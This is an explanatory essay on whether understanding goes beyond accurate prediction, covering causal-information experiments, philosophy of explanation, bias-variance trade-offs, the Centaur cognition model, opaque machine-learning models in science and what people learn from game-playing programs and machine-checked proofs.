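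The small diagrams may have worked partly as hints, because they showed only the causes that led to the answer the researchers had marked as correct. They strongly influenced answers to a question about Daniel, who was overweight and could either add vegetables to his weekend cooking or fast-forward through television commercials. Without a diagram, 96% of people chose the vegetables and 1% the commercials. With a small diagram showing that food advertising affects diet and diet affects weight, 55% chose the vegetables and 44% the commercials. The researchers didn't count either answer as wrong, but skipping commercials is a roundabout way to improve one's diet.

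When people could choose how much information to see, those who chose the small diagrams again did best, with about 80% correct, while those who wanted no information averaged 65%. People who were more confident about making decisions on these topics were slightly less accurate (a correlation of −0.15), though they rated their confidence only after answering.

Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues (2025), in *Causal information changes how we reason*, asked 337 people to write down their reasons for decisions about health and savings. Accuracy was 61.6% with no causal information, 53.5% with text and 50.1% with a diagram. People given no causal information relied more on prior knowledge and experience, and those who mentioned them were more likely to be right. Among people given a diagram, those who mentioned them were no more likely to be right. People who read the text did worse if it partly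 matched their beliefs, perhaps because they had to reconcile the two. The study was exploratory, so this explanation still needs testing.

Some answers also reflected people's preferences. One participant recommended exercise because they thought doctors prescribe too many drugs. Another thought a healthy diet was harder to keep up than exercising three times a week. These people may have understood the causal information but disagreed about what was practical. A lower score in these experiments means that fewer people chose the researchers' preferred answer, not necessarily that people made worse decisions.

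These experiments show that correct causal information can make people's choices less accurate, but they are weak evidence that understanding has that effect. Someone shown a diagram of what affects weight has been given an explanation, but may not understand it well enough to apply it to Jane. Where researchers measured what people knew, knowledge tended to help or make no difference. Zheng and colleagues found that people who scored higher on a test of financial knowledge were more likely to answer the savings question correctly, although the diabetes quiz scores in the 2020 conference paper were unrelated to people's decisions. *Understanding the Impact of Metacognitive Ability on Decision-Making with Causal Diagrams*, by Korshakova and Kleinberg, reports a newer experiment on managing diabetes, in which people who knew more made more accurate decisions, while people who thought they knew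 more made less accurate ones.

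## Is understanding more than accurate prediction?

Understanding is more than the ability to predict accurately under ordinary conditions, because someone can predict well from a sign without knowing why the sign is reliable. It is less clear whether understanding is more than the ability to predict accurately under all conditions, including those someone has deliberately changed.

### Explaining as predicting after the fact

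In 1948, the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that explanations and predictions have the same logical form, a claim known as the symmetry thesis. In both, we deduce an event from general laws and particular circumstances. Suppose a pond freezes overnight. We can deduce this from the law that fresh water freezes below 0°C and the fact that the pond got colder than that. The deduction is an explanation if we make it in the morning, after seeing the ice, and a prediction if we make it the evening before.

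Hempel's account of explanation leaves little for understanding to add to accurate prediction. Chirimuuta (2020), in *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience*, quotes his remark that an explanatory argument shows the event "was to be expected", and that this is the sense in which it helps us understand why the event occurred.

*From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) describes two standard counterexamples to the idea that a correct deduction is enough for an explanation. In one, the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, so a 10-metre flagpole casts a 10-metre shadow on level ground. We can deduce the length of the shadow from the height of the pole, and this explains why the shadow is that long. We can also deduce the height of the pole from the length of the shadow, but this doesn't explain why the pole is 10 metres tall. It is that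 tall because somebody ordered one that size.

The other counterexample is a barometer. Its needle falls before a storm, so we can use it to predict storms, but the falling needle doesn't explain them. Low air pressure moves the needle and also brings the storm.

Michael Scriven argued against the thesis from the opposite direction, with a case we can explain but could not have predicted. Paresis is a brain disease that develops only in people who have had untreated syphilis for years, and most of those people never get it. If a man has paresis, his syphilis seems to explain it. But a doctor who knew about the syphilis beforehand would still have predicted that the man would not develop paresis.

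Hempel replied that syphilis is not an adequate explanation because it rarely leads to paresis. Whether he was right depends on which people we compare. Syphilis explains why this man has paresis and his uninfected brother doesn't, even though we would have expected neither to get it. It doesn't explain why he developed paresis when another man with syphilis did not. A defender of the thesis can insist on the second comparison, so the case is a weaker counterexample than the flagpole.

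### A barometer set by coin flip

We can use the barometer to calculate how much difference an explanation makes. Suppose storms come on 30% of days, and the needle falls before 90% of storms and on 5% of calm days. Someone who predicts a storm only when the needle falls will be right on 90% of stormy days and 95% of calm ones, or 93.5% of all days (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.95). Someone who predicts calm weather every day will be right only 70% of the time.

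Suppose that a child starts setting the needle every morning by flipping a coin. The needle then falls on half of all days, regardless of the coming weather, so the man's accuracy drops to 50%. His neighbour knows that air pressure normally moves the needle, so when she sees what the child is doing, she ignores the barometer. She predicts calm weather every day and is right 70% of the time.

| | Needle works normally | Needle set by coin flip |
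|---|---|---|
| Man who follows the needle | 93.5% | 50% |
| Neighbour who knows that pressure moves it | 93.5% | 70% |

No test of accuracy on ordinary days could distinguish these two people. With the barometer broken, the man would make about five mistakes in ten days instead of fewer than one, so he would eventually notice that something was wrong. But he would have to make those mistakes first, while his neighbour can work out what to do without ever having seen a broken barometer.

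James Woodward builds his account of explanation around this difference. In his view, an explanation shows what an outcome depends on, so we can work out what would have happened if things had been different. We do this by imagining an intervention, a change to one thing that can affect the outcome only through that thing. The child's coin is an intervention on the needle because it moves the needle without changing the air pressure. The storms arrive as before, so the needle doesn't explain them.

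The same test works for the flagpole. If we cut two metres off the pole, the shadow gets two metres shorter. If we shorten the shadow by shining a floodlight on the end of it, the pole stays the same height.

Woodward's account is about explanations, while Alison Hills describes what a person must be able to do to understand one. Someone who understands why something is so can follow an explanation of it, give one in her own words, and draw the right conclusion about a similar case with different facts. Only the last of these abilities can't be gained by memorising. Someone who has memorised "storms come when the air pressure drops" would pass a quiz on storms, but he might still trust the child's needle.

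### Would enough prediction amount to understanding?

Someone who thinks that understanding is only prediction can accept all of this. The man with the barometer predicted badly once the child interfered, so a test that included broken barometers would have shown that he lacked understanding. Perhaps understanding is accurate prediction across a wide enough range of cases, including interventions, and the usual tests are too narrow.

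Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, defends a view close to this, meant to cover people as well as machines. On his account, someone understands a property of a system if they have an internal model of the system that captures real regularities, has a stable connection to the system and supports reliable predictions. A regularity is real if we can describe it more briefly than by listing all the data and the description predicts clearly better than chance. Understanding comes in degrees, and someone who has only memorised the data has none.

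The man who follows the needle arguably has a little understanding on this account, because his rule, "Storm if it falls", is much shorter than a year of weather records and is usually right. But the rule no longer predicts the weather once the child touches the barometer. Freeborn doesn't claim that his conditions are enough for the understanding that comes from a causal explanation, so his account is compatible with Woodward's.

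An imaginary oracle, a black box that predicts every observation perfectly, is a harder case for the prediction view. In an argument that Chirimuuta describes, Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks say the oracle would not count as a scientific theory, because scientists want to grasp how the predictions come about and to develop a feeling for what will happen in a particular situation. By de Regt's test, scientists find a theory intelligible if they can recognise its characteristic consequences in rough outline without doing the exact calculations.

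Suppose the oracle could also answer questions about interventions, so that its owner could get the right answer to any "what if" question about storms. She still wouldn't know what to expect until she asked, and if the oracle broke, she would know no more about new cases than before she bought it. If we said that she understood storms, we would also have to say that a pupil understands physics as long as the teacher is there to answer every question.

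So access to accurate predictions, however many, is not enough for understanding. The prediction view is more plausible if people have to make the predictions themselves, from something they have grasped. Posner and colleagues offer one account of what they grasp, describing explanation as finding the smallest set of reusable mechanisms that accounts for the most observations. The neighbour's knowledge of air pressure, unlike the rule about the needle, can help her explain why her ears pop in an aeroplane and why water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain.

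### The case for putting prediction first

These arguments assume that we have the right explanation, but researchers often have little evidence that the explanation they prefer is right. Several statisticians and psychologists have concluded that science should pay more attention to prediction.

In 2001, Leo Breiman made the best-known case for checking statistical models by how well they predict new cases. Statisticians usually assumed that a fairly simple equation had produced their data, fitted that equation, and used it to draw conclusions about the world. Breiman objected that if the equation is a poor match for nature, the conclusions may be wrong. He also pointed out that many models can fit the same data about equally well while disagreeing about which variables matter. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime.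 A researcher who fits only one model can therefore miss others that fit about as well but support different conclusions.

Tal Yarkoni and Jacob Westfall made a similar argument about psychology in 2017. According to *The Prediction-Explanation Fallacy* (Del Giudice, 2024), they wanted psychologists to worry less about elegant causal theories and to judge their work mainly by how well it predicts new data. Models designed to explain existing data tend to overfit, and then do badly on new samples. This is a strong argument because people easily feel that they understand something, and even a satisfying theory can make wrong predictions about new people.

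Galit Shmueli's argument from 2010 is different, because it applies even when researchers know the true explanation. She pointed out that a false model can predict better than the true one. To see how, call the outcome on a new day *y*. It is the sum of *f*, the average outcome on days with the same cues, and a chance part *e*. A model fitted to one sample of days predicts *p*. Fitted to another sample, it would predict something slightly different, so call its average prediction over all possible samples *m*. The error on the new day is then

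*y* − *p* = *e* + (*f* − *m*) + (*m* − *p*)

If we square this and average it over many days and samples, the products of different terms disappear. Chance on the new day has nothing to do with the old sample, and the average of *p* is *m*. This leaves

expected squared error = noise + bias² + variance

Noise is the average of *e*², which no model can reduce. Bias is *f* − *m*, the amount by which the model is wrong on average. Variance measures how much its predictions change from one sample to another.

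Suppose sales at the ice-cream kiosk depend strongly on the temperature and slightly on the wind. The true model includes both, so it has no bias. But the owner has to estimate both effects from a few weeks of records, and her estimates will vary a good deal depending on which weeks she recorded. A simpler model that leaves out the wind is false, but it gives her less to estimate.

| Model | Noise | Bias² | Variance | Expected squared error |
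|---|---|---|---|---|
| True (temperature and wind) | 10 | 0 | 4 | 14 |
| False (temperature only) | 10 | 1 | 2 | 13 |

The false model predicts better because the owner has so little data. Variance shrinks roughly in proportion as the sample grows, so with twice as many records both models would score 12, and with four times as many the true model would predict better, scoring 11 against 11.5. Del Giudice points out that truer explanations are guaranteed to predict better only when measurement and sampling errors are negligible, which they rarely are in psychology.

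Shmueli's argument is good advice for forecasters, but it counts against the idea that understanding is only prediction. If the owner wants to know whether a windbreak would increase her sales, she can't find out from the false model, even though it forecasts better. Yarkoni and Westfall accept that a psychologically implausible model can predict better than a more realistic one. They recommend prediction as a goal for psychologists without claiming that it is the same as explanation.

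Del Giudice uses the term "prediction-explanation fallacy" for treating a model designed for prediction as an explanation without considering what its designers gave up to improve prediction. For example, a popular technique called the lasso sets many weak effects to exactly zero, because models with few effects often predict well even when many small effects exist. Psychologists use it to draw networks of psychiatric symptoms, with lines between related symptoms. In a small sample, the lasso tends to produce a network with few lines whatever the true pattern is, so a researcher may wrongly conclude that most symptoms are unrelated.

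A variable can also improve predictions for reasons unrelated to its importance. For example, researchers may have measured it more precisely than the others. Very large models, with more parameters than data points, can often avoid both high bias and high variance, but Del Giudice argues that they are usually too complicated to serve as explanations.

### Does understanding have to be true?

The owner's false model leaves out something she may need to know. But other false accounts seem to help people understand. The formula *d* = ½*gt*² ignores air resistance, yet a pupil who has grasped it understands falling objects better than one who has memorised a table of measurements. Scientists use many such deliberate simplifications, called idealisations. For instance, a common theory of gases treats molecules as points with no size.

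Some philosophers, called factivists, say that understanding requires truth. A medieval physician could fluently and confidently explain illnesses as imbalances of the four humours, but he didn't understand the illnesses. Catherine Elgin and other non-factivists think that idealisations can give real understanding even though they are not literally true. De Regt reaches a similar position by treating understanding as a skill in using theories.

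Chirimuuta supports the non-factivists with two cases from neuroscience. Researchers who study vision or movement build models that predict how neurons will respond. Older models were mostly simple, and a scientist could see some of their consequences without calculating, for example that more light in the region that excites a visual neuron will produce a stronger response. Artificial neural networks now predict these responses far more accurately, but the relationship they have learned is hard to see in their connection weights. Chirimuuta argues that the most accurate models now contribute less to understanding the brain than those of 20 years earlier did. She thinks a non-factive account explains this trade-off better than a factive one.

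If understanding came from having a true account, a model that predicts better, and is presumably closer to the truth, should provide more of it. But factivists can fairly reply that truth is necessary for understanding, not sufficient, because people also have to grasp it, and nobody has grasped what is in the weights. The kiosk example also shows that a model can predict better without being closer to the truth. And some of the understanding that scientists lost may have been an illusion, since Chirimuuta notes that the simple models were accurate only in a limited range of artificial experiments.

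Factivists can also account for idealisations. Michael Strevens has argued that an idealisation conveys the truth that whatever it leaves out makes no important difference. Someone who uses ½*gt*² for a cannonball dropped from a balcony relies on the fact that air hardly matters there. If she used it for a feather, we would doubt that she understood the formula. This seems to me to describe correctly what she needs to know, but a non-factivist could call the same knowledge a skill, so the two sides disagree mainly about whether to describe it as a set of true beliefs.

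### What understanding is good for

Philosophers also disagree about why understanding is worth having. Lombrozo quotes Strevens's view that "if science provides anything of intrinsic value, it is explanation". On this view, prediction and control are useful, but people who pursue science for its own sake do so to understand. Others value explanation for what it lets us do. Hempel and Oppenheim wrote in 1948 that explanation is important because of its potential predictive force. But in 1962 Hempel described curiosity as a second basic motive for science, besides the desire to predict and control events.

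The psychologist Fritz Heider gave an everyday example of the practical view. If he found sand on his desk, he would want to know why. He said this was not idle curiosity, because he couldn't expect to control what happened to his desk until he traced the sand to its source. If the ceiling is crumbling, for instance, wiping the desk will not help for long.

Lombrozo argues that if explanations have practical value, psychologists should be able to measure it. Much of her evidence comes from the experiments with robots and gears, in which people who explained found broader patterns or learned more about a mechanism. She also cites studies in which explaining helped children make difficult changes in their thinking, such as realising that spreading out a row of objects doesn't change how many there are. She claims that explaining helps people predict and control events indirectly, by helping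 them form and test useful theories.

Explaining has practical value, but it doesn't always help people learn. For instance, it made people worse at learning about vehicles that followed no general rule. Lombrozo attributes both the benefit and the harm to the fact that explaining restricts the possibilities people consider, which helps only when the truth is among them.

None of this shows that understanding has no value of its own. To find out, we would have to remove its practical benefits and see whether any value was left, which we can do by imagining the oracle. If it gave us every prediction and told us how to control everything, many of us would probably still want to know why things happen. That wish is weak evidence for either side. Strevens could take it as support for his view, but people might also go on wanting explanations because explanations have usually been useful, just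 as they enjoy sweet food when they don't need the calories.

### Does Centaur explain how people think?

Psychologists are having a version of this argument about Centaur, a language model that predicts people's choices in experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, published in *Nature* in 2025. They trained Meta's Llama 3.1 further on about 10.7 million choices that 60,092 people made in 160 experiments. They wrote out each experiment as text so that the model could predict each choice from the instructions and the person's earlier choices.

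Binz and colleagues first tested Centaur on people whose choices it had not seen. On average, it assigned a probability of about 64% to the choice a person made. Existing cognitive models, which psychologists had designed for particular tasks, averaged about 57%. These are geometric averages, calculated from the published log-likelihoods. Centaur did better in all but one of the experiments for which the team had a cognitive model.

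Centaur also did well on less familiar experiments. These are better tests than new participants in an old experiment, because the task itself has changed. Psychologists often study learning with games in which people choose repeatedly among options, such as slot machines, and learn from experience how well each one pays. Centaur's training data included such games with two options and with more than three, but none with exactly three. In a game with three, Centaur gave people's actual choices an average probability of about 66%, compared with 38% for the cognitive model and 33% for guessing.

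Binz and colleagues, who built Centaur, see a model that predicts behaviour in many settings as a first step toward a unified theory of the mind. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, think it is a step in the wrong direction. Like Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025) in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, they praise the collection of data. But they argue that a theory of cognition has to describe mechanisms, such as how people store and retrieve memories, and Centaur doesn't propose any. When it predicts that someone will take 753 milliseconds to press a button, for example, it is just predicting the next piece of text, without any account of what the person does in that time.

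Orr and colleagues also object that Centaur rules out too little. No serious theory of memory allows people to remember long lists of words better than short ones. If people did remember long lists better, that would be evidence against those theories, but researchers could train a model like Centaur on the new data and it would probably predict them well. If Centaur's predictions failed, the reason would also be unclear, since the fault could lie in the training data, the network's design or any of its 70 billion parameters.

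Binz and colleagues report that Centaur predicts people better than it predicts other things. In a study of economic games, it correctly predicted 64% of human responses but only 35% of an artificial player's. But this doesn't answer the objection. Centaur is specific to people because its training data came from people, not because it contains a claim about how minds work.

Wei Liu and Nai Ding of Zhejiang University tested whether Centaur uses the instructions for a task. The Brighter Side of News' *New study challenges claim that AI can think like a human* reports that they removed the instructions from four tasks, or replaced them with an instruction to always choose the letter J. Centaur predicted the original choices less accurately than it did with the proper instructions, but still more accurately than the cognitive models on all four tasks. Liu and Ding think Centaur probably overfitted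 the data and did not understand the tasks, according to SciTechDaily's *Did Scientists Overestimate AI's Ability To Think Like Humans?*.

The experiment resembles the child's interference with the barometer. People told to choose J would mostly choose J, so a model that understood how instructions affect people should have changed its predictions. But the test is not quite fair, because the text still included the participant's earlier choices, which didn't follow the new instruction. A person using those choices to predict the next one might reasonably ignore the instruction too. Liu and Ding also removed everything except the choices, and Centaur still did better than the cognitive models on two of the four tasks. So some of its success comes from patterns in people's recent choices, which are useful for prediction but explain little about why people made them.

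Accurate prediction might be enough for some purposes. Musslick (2025) discusses using Centaur to simulate participants, so that researchers could test an experiment before running it on people. A reliable simulator could be very useful even if nobody knew why it worked. But it would have to accurately predict the results of experiments nobody has run, including ones with unusual instructions, and the Zhejiang results give some reason to doubt that Centaur would.

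Binz and colleagues also used Centaur to look for an explanation of an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, generated the hypothesis that people choose the product with more positive ratings and use the best expert's opinion only to break ties. This rule fitted the choices better than the strategies in the original study, but worse than Centaur. On a measure of misfit that penalises complicated models, the rule scored 181.7 and Centaur 72.5.

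The researchers then looked at the choices Centaur had predicted but the rule had missed. In all of them, people had chosen a product with fewer positive ratings because a better expert liked it. So the researchers changed the rule to a weighted average of the two considerations, and its score improved to 71.7. The new rule fits about as well as Centaur, and anyone can use it to work out what people would choose if the best expert changed his mind. That prediction could still be wrong, since a rule that fits people's choices may not describe how they make them.

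## Can an accurate but opaque model help people understand the world?

An accurate but opaque model can help people understand the world if they can test the ideas it suggests. For example, Centaur's predictions showed researchers which choices their rule about product ratings had missed. But the researchers had to find a better rule themselves, and many people who use opaque models get only predictions. Some philosophers attribute these people's limited understanding to the model's opacity, while others attribute it to a lack of evidence connecting the model to the world.

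### Three equally opaque networks

Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that missing evidence is the main obstacle to understanding the world through an opaque model. She begins with a model that is easy to follow. Thomas Schelling used two kinds of coins on a checkerboard to represent people of two races. If more than 70% of a coin's neighbours were of the other kind, he moved it to the nearest empty square, and he continued until no coin needed to move. The board ended up segregated, even though every coin would have stayed where it was with only 30% of its neighbours of its own kind.

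Schelling's model showed that mild preferences could produce segregation, but not that they had done so in any real city. Researchers found limited evidence for that only years later. Sullivan uses the term "link uncertainty" for a lack of evidence connecting a model to the thing it is supposed to explain. Schelling's model had a lot of link uncertainty at first, although it was completely transparent. If he had run it on a computer, in a programming language he couldn't read, he would have learned just as much about segregation.

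Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque. The first looks at photographs of moles and picks out melanomas. Doctors already know a lot about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so there is little link uncertainty, and Sullivan thinks the network can help them understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy. (Its developers trained it mainly on white skin, so this doesn't extend to other patients.)

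The second network, Deep Patient, uses medical records to predict illnesses such as schizophrenia. It had trouble predicting diabetes without complications, which should have been easy. Its developers suspected this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so the frequency of testing didn't distinguish the patients who would develop it. This suggests that for other illnesses the network relies partly on doctors' decisions to order tests, which are signs of disease but not causes of it.

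The third network guesses people's sexual orientation from dating-site photographs of white Americans. Given five photographs each of a gay person and a straight person, it identified which was which 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. Its developers took this as support for a theory that hormones in the womb influence sexual orientation. But they also noted that the network was using grooming and the conventions of dating photographs, which have nothing to do with those hormones. Sullivan concludes that, despite its accuracy, the network explains nothing about the origins of sexual orientation.

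Since the networks are equally opaque, opacity can't explain why one provides more understanding than another. This is a good argument that evidence matters, but a weaker argument that opacity doesn't matter. Researchers could dismiss the third network's support for the hormone theory only because they had learned something about what it was responding to. Sullivan accepts that they need some knowledge of this kind. She mentions a network for telling dogs from wolves that relied on snow in the background. A map showing which parts of each image were important to the network can reveal this fault. In a later article, *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, she adds that researchers need both stronger evidence and more transparency when mistakes would do more harm.

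### Does the network contain an explanation?

Beisbart (2025), in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, replies that researchers can have excellent evidence that a network tracks the world and still be unable to explain anything with it. On his account, a scientist who trains a network and gets a correct prediction from it doesn't understand why the predicted event happens unless she also has a correct explanation that she has good reason to accept and can use to answer questions about similar cases. She would have to get that explanation from the network, and she usually can't tell whether it contains one.

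Beisbart gives the example of networks that predict the weather from earlier weather. Their developers used almost no meteorology, yet the predictions were only slightly worse than those of a leading European forecasting centre. If the networks correctly predict a storm, the scientist can say only that certain temperatures and pressures went in and that a function she can't describe turned them into the prediction. The function might amount to a law of nature, a description of causes, or a collection of correlations.

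She would be better off with a conventional computer simulation of the weather. Nobody can follow all its calculations either, but its programmers built it from the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move and also explain many things besides weather. She therefore knows that the simulation contains an explanation. Her problem with the network is specifically that she has no description of what it is doing in terms of air, heat and water, since the simulation is also too complicated to follow.

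Researchers once recovered Newton's law of gravitation from a neural network they had trained on the orbits of real planets. But Beisbart describes this as "explanation in, explanation out", because the researchers had designed the network around forces between pairs of bodies and built in two of Newton's laws of motion.

Beisbart and Sullivan disagree less than they seem to, because Beisbart allows that people can learn about causes by running a model many times with different inputs. In one study, a model of the earth's temperature reproduced the observed warming when its inputs included human influences on the climate, but not when researchers left them out. This supports the view that people cause at least part of the warming. But this reasoning works only if the model gets the relationships right and nothing important is missing from the inputs, and researchers must already know a good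 deal about the climate to judge that. The experiment also doesn't show how greenhouse gases trap heat.

### A network that predicts orbits

Researchers can test whether an accurate network has learned the laws behind its data if they already know those laws. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses planetary orbits for this test. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions very accurately because he had worked out that they travel in ellipses, but he could not explain why they do. Newton's laws explained the ellipses and also applied to problems unrelated to planets. The paper tests whether a network that predicts as well as Kepler has also learned what Newton discovered.

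Researchers used Newton's laws to simulate ten million sequences of planets orbiting suns, then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions for solar systems it had not seen had an *R*² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

The researchers then gave the network new tasks, each with only a little training data. They reasoned that someone who knows Newton's laws can learn a lot from a few examples, because the laws rule out most possibilities. Under these laws, an orbit's future depends only on its state, which consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. So they created 100 small datasets in which the right answer was a simple function of the state. After training on these, the network often gave similar answers for orbits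 in very different states, and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

Next they trained it to predict the force on a planet. By Newton's law this is

*F* = *G* × *m*₁ × *m*₂ ÷ *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. If the distance doubles, the force falls to a quarter. The network learned from 1% of the true forces in our own solar system and predicted the rest badly. The researchers also trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, and used a program that searches for formulas to find the one that best described its answers.

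They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different laws, none of them Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × *m*₁)), which doesn't involve distance. When they gave a comparison model the true state of each orbit, the same search found Newton's law every time.

The network therefore predicted orbits almost perfectly without having learned a single law of gravity that it could apply to a new task. Vafa and colleagues think it had learned a collection of separate rules of thumb. They found a similar result when they trained a network to suggest moves in the board game Othello and then tested whether it could reconstruct the board. The reconstructed board was often wrong but often allowed the same moves as the real one, so the network had kept just enough information about the board to suggest moves.

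### Kepler or Newton

The failure may have come from the design of the network. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) point out that Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave the network no information about which bins were adjacent. The network had to learn the layout of space from the data, and learned it poorly. Liu and colleagues instead gave their networks ordinary coordinates, and added random errors to the training data to make the networks more robust to their own errors.

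They then varied how many earlier positions a network could use for each prediction, and searched inside the network for numbers that matched either the shape of the ellipse or the force on the planet. The table gives the approximate *R*² of the best match.

| Earlier positions available | Shape of the ellipse | Gravitational force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.999 |

Given 100 past positions of a planet, the network seems to fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve, as Kepler might have done. Two positions are too few to fit an ellipse, but they show where the planet is and how it is moving, which in Newton's theory is enough to work out what happens next. With only two positions, the network therefore seems to calculate the force.

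The Kepler-like network made more accurate predictions, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to errors in any one of them. Someone who chose between the two networks by accuracy alone would have picked the one that left out the force. This illustrates Shmueli's point that the model closer to the truth may predict less well. Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newton-like network would do better on orbits very different from those it was trained on.

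The result shows that ordinary networks can pick up something like Newton's law, but the method wouldn't have helped Newton discover it. Liu and colleagues limited the network to two positions because they knew the form of his laws, and they found the force inside it because they knew what to look for. They reply that assuming the near future depends only on the immediate past is much weaker than building in the laws of motion. But a scientist studying an unexplained phenomenon wouldn't know whether that assumption was right. Finding numbers in the network that match the force also doesn't prove that the network used them to make its predictions, and Beisbart would say that it contains an explanation only if it did.

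### From the model to the world

Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that finding which inputs an opaque model relies on doesn't show that those inputs matter in the world, however good the model and the explanation are. Many scientists hope to get past a model's opacity by using AI explanations to draw this conclusion. For example, they train a network to predict a disease, use a program to find which inputs it relied on most, and conclude that these inputs matter in the disease itself.

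Scientists check the network by comparing its predictions with what happens, and they check the explanation by comparing it with the network. Neither check compares how the network works with how the disease works, so passing both can't show that they work alike. A more detailed explanation doesn't help, because the extra detail is also about the network.

Suppose we had only the Kepler-like network to predict a planet's orbit, and a perfectly faithful explanation of that network. The explanation would be that the network fits an ellipse to the planet's past positions and predicts that the planet will keep following it. This would be true of the network, and its predictions would be excellent, but the planet's actual motion isn't produced by fitting an ellipse to its past positions.

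Oh and Jin accept that such explanations can suggest hypotheses. But to treat a hypothesis as a serious candidate, scientists need outside support, such as an established theory, evidence from similar systems they already understand, or an experiment that changes the thing in question. Beisbart's climate example needed the same kind of outside knowledge. Sullivan would probably agree, since this kind of evidence reduces link uncertainty.

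The argument is strongest when scientists have tested the network only on ordinary cases. If a network also correctly predicted the results of a very wide range of interventions, we could learn a lot about what the outcomes depend on from a faithful account of which inputs changed its answers. By Woodward's standard, that is much of what an explanation should contain. But scientists would have to carry out the interventions to know that the predictions were right, so they would again be relying on evidence from outside the network.

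### What players learn from game programs

Link uncertainty is much less of a problem in board games, because the program and the people play by the same rules. If people can learn from an opaque model at all, they should be able to learn from one that plays board games.

In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used a strong Go program to estimate the quality of more than 5.8 million moves played by professionals from 1950 to 2021. The professionals' decisions improved after programs overtook people. They also played more moves that nobody had recorded before, and these tended to be better than earlier new moves.

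*Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier conference paper by Shin and two colleagues, examined what the players were learning from. At first they could see only the moves AlphaGo had chosen. Later, the free program Leela Zero also showed them its assessments of the alternatives. Most of the improvement seems to have come after players could see these assessments. That fits the idea that people need more than correct answers, but the comparison isn't an experiment. By then, professionals had also had longer to study, and they could practise against Leela Zero, a superhuman opponent, whenever they liked.

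It is also unclear how much the professionals understood. A player who memorises the openings a program plays most often will get a higher score from another program, and her moves may be absent from earlier game records even though she didn't come up with them. Testing players on positions they couldn't have prepared for, or asking them why a move works, would give better evidence of understanding.

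An experiment with chess grandmasters came closer to this. AlphaZero, also from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2022) found that many patterns inside the program corresponded to ideas that human players use, although it had never seen a human game. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025) looked for patterns that did not correspond to human ideas but that people might be able to learn, then tried to teach these patterns to four grandmasters.

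The grandmasters first tried puzzles that involved a concept, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles involving the same concept. The last stage tested transfer, though to very similar problems. According to the 2023 preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, correct answers for one concept rose from none out of four to two out of four, but the teaching failed for another.

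The experiment had only four participants, no comparison group and few puzzles, so some of the improvement could be due to practice or to easier puzzles at the end. It does show that researchers can find concepts inside an opaque program that some of the world's best players don't already use, and turn them into lessons. It didn't establish whether the grandmasters could explain the concepts afterwards. Someone can learn to choose better moves in a type of position by getting used to what works, as people did when they learned to run the sugar factory.

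### Proofs that nobody has digested

In mathematics, people can sometimes be practically certain that a machine's answer is right and still want to understand it. A mathematician can write a proof in a formal language, and a program called a proof assistant will check that every step follows from the ones before.

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from a model it had not released. Many come with machine-checked proofs, but mathematicians will have to read the rest closely before anyone can rely on their results. Even when a proof has been checked, somebody has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the theorem in the manuscript, because a program could correctly verify a proof of the wrong statement.

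If a proof passes both tests, we know that the theorem is true, but we may not know why. For example, the first few odd numbers always add up to a square: 1 + 3 is 4, 1 + 3 + 5 is 9, and 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 is 16. To prove it, suppose the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*². The next odd number is 2*n* + 1, which brings the total to *n*² + 2*n* + 1, or (*n* + 1)². Since the pattern holds for the first odd number, it holds for all of them. Every step is correct, but a reader could follow the proof and still think the result was a coincidence.

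We can make a square with *n* tiles on each side one tile wider and taller by adding *n* tiles along one side, *n* along another and one in the corner. That is 2*n* + 1 tiles, the next odd number, so adding consecutive odd numbers builds bigger squares. Someone who sees this can use the same idea to find the sum of the first *n* even numbers. If she starts with two tiles side by side and enlarges the rectangle in the same way, she adds four tiles, then six, then eight, so the sum is *n* × (*n* + 1). A proof assistant would accept either argument, but she couldn't tell from its result which one had taught her more.

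Mathematicians have argued about this since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ (the four-colour theorem). The computer had to check more than a thousand cases. As Beisbart recounts, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that people couldn't survey the computer's reasoning, and Paul Teller replied that they could survey it with the computer's help. Beisbart answers that we usually want to know what people understand on their own rather than together with the computer.

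In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the mathematician William Thurston wrote that people argued over the four-colour theorem because they wanted to understand the proof as well as know that the theorem was true. He thought doubts about its truth had little to do with the argument. In his view, the job of mathematicians is to help people understand mathematics, and proving theorems is only part of that job.

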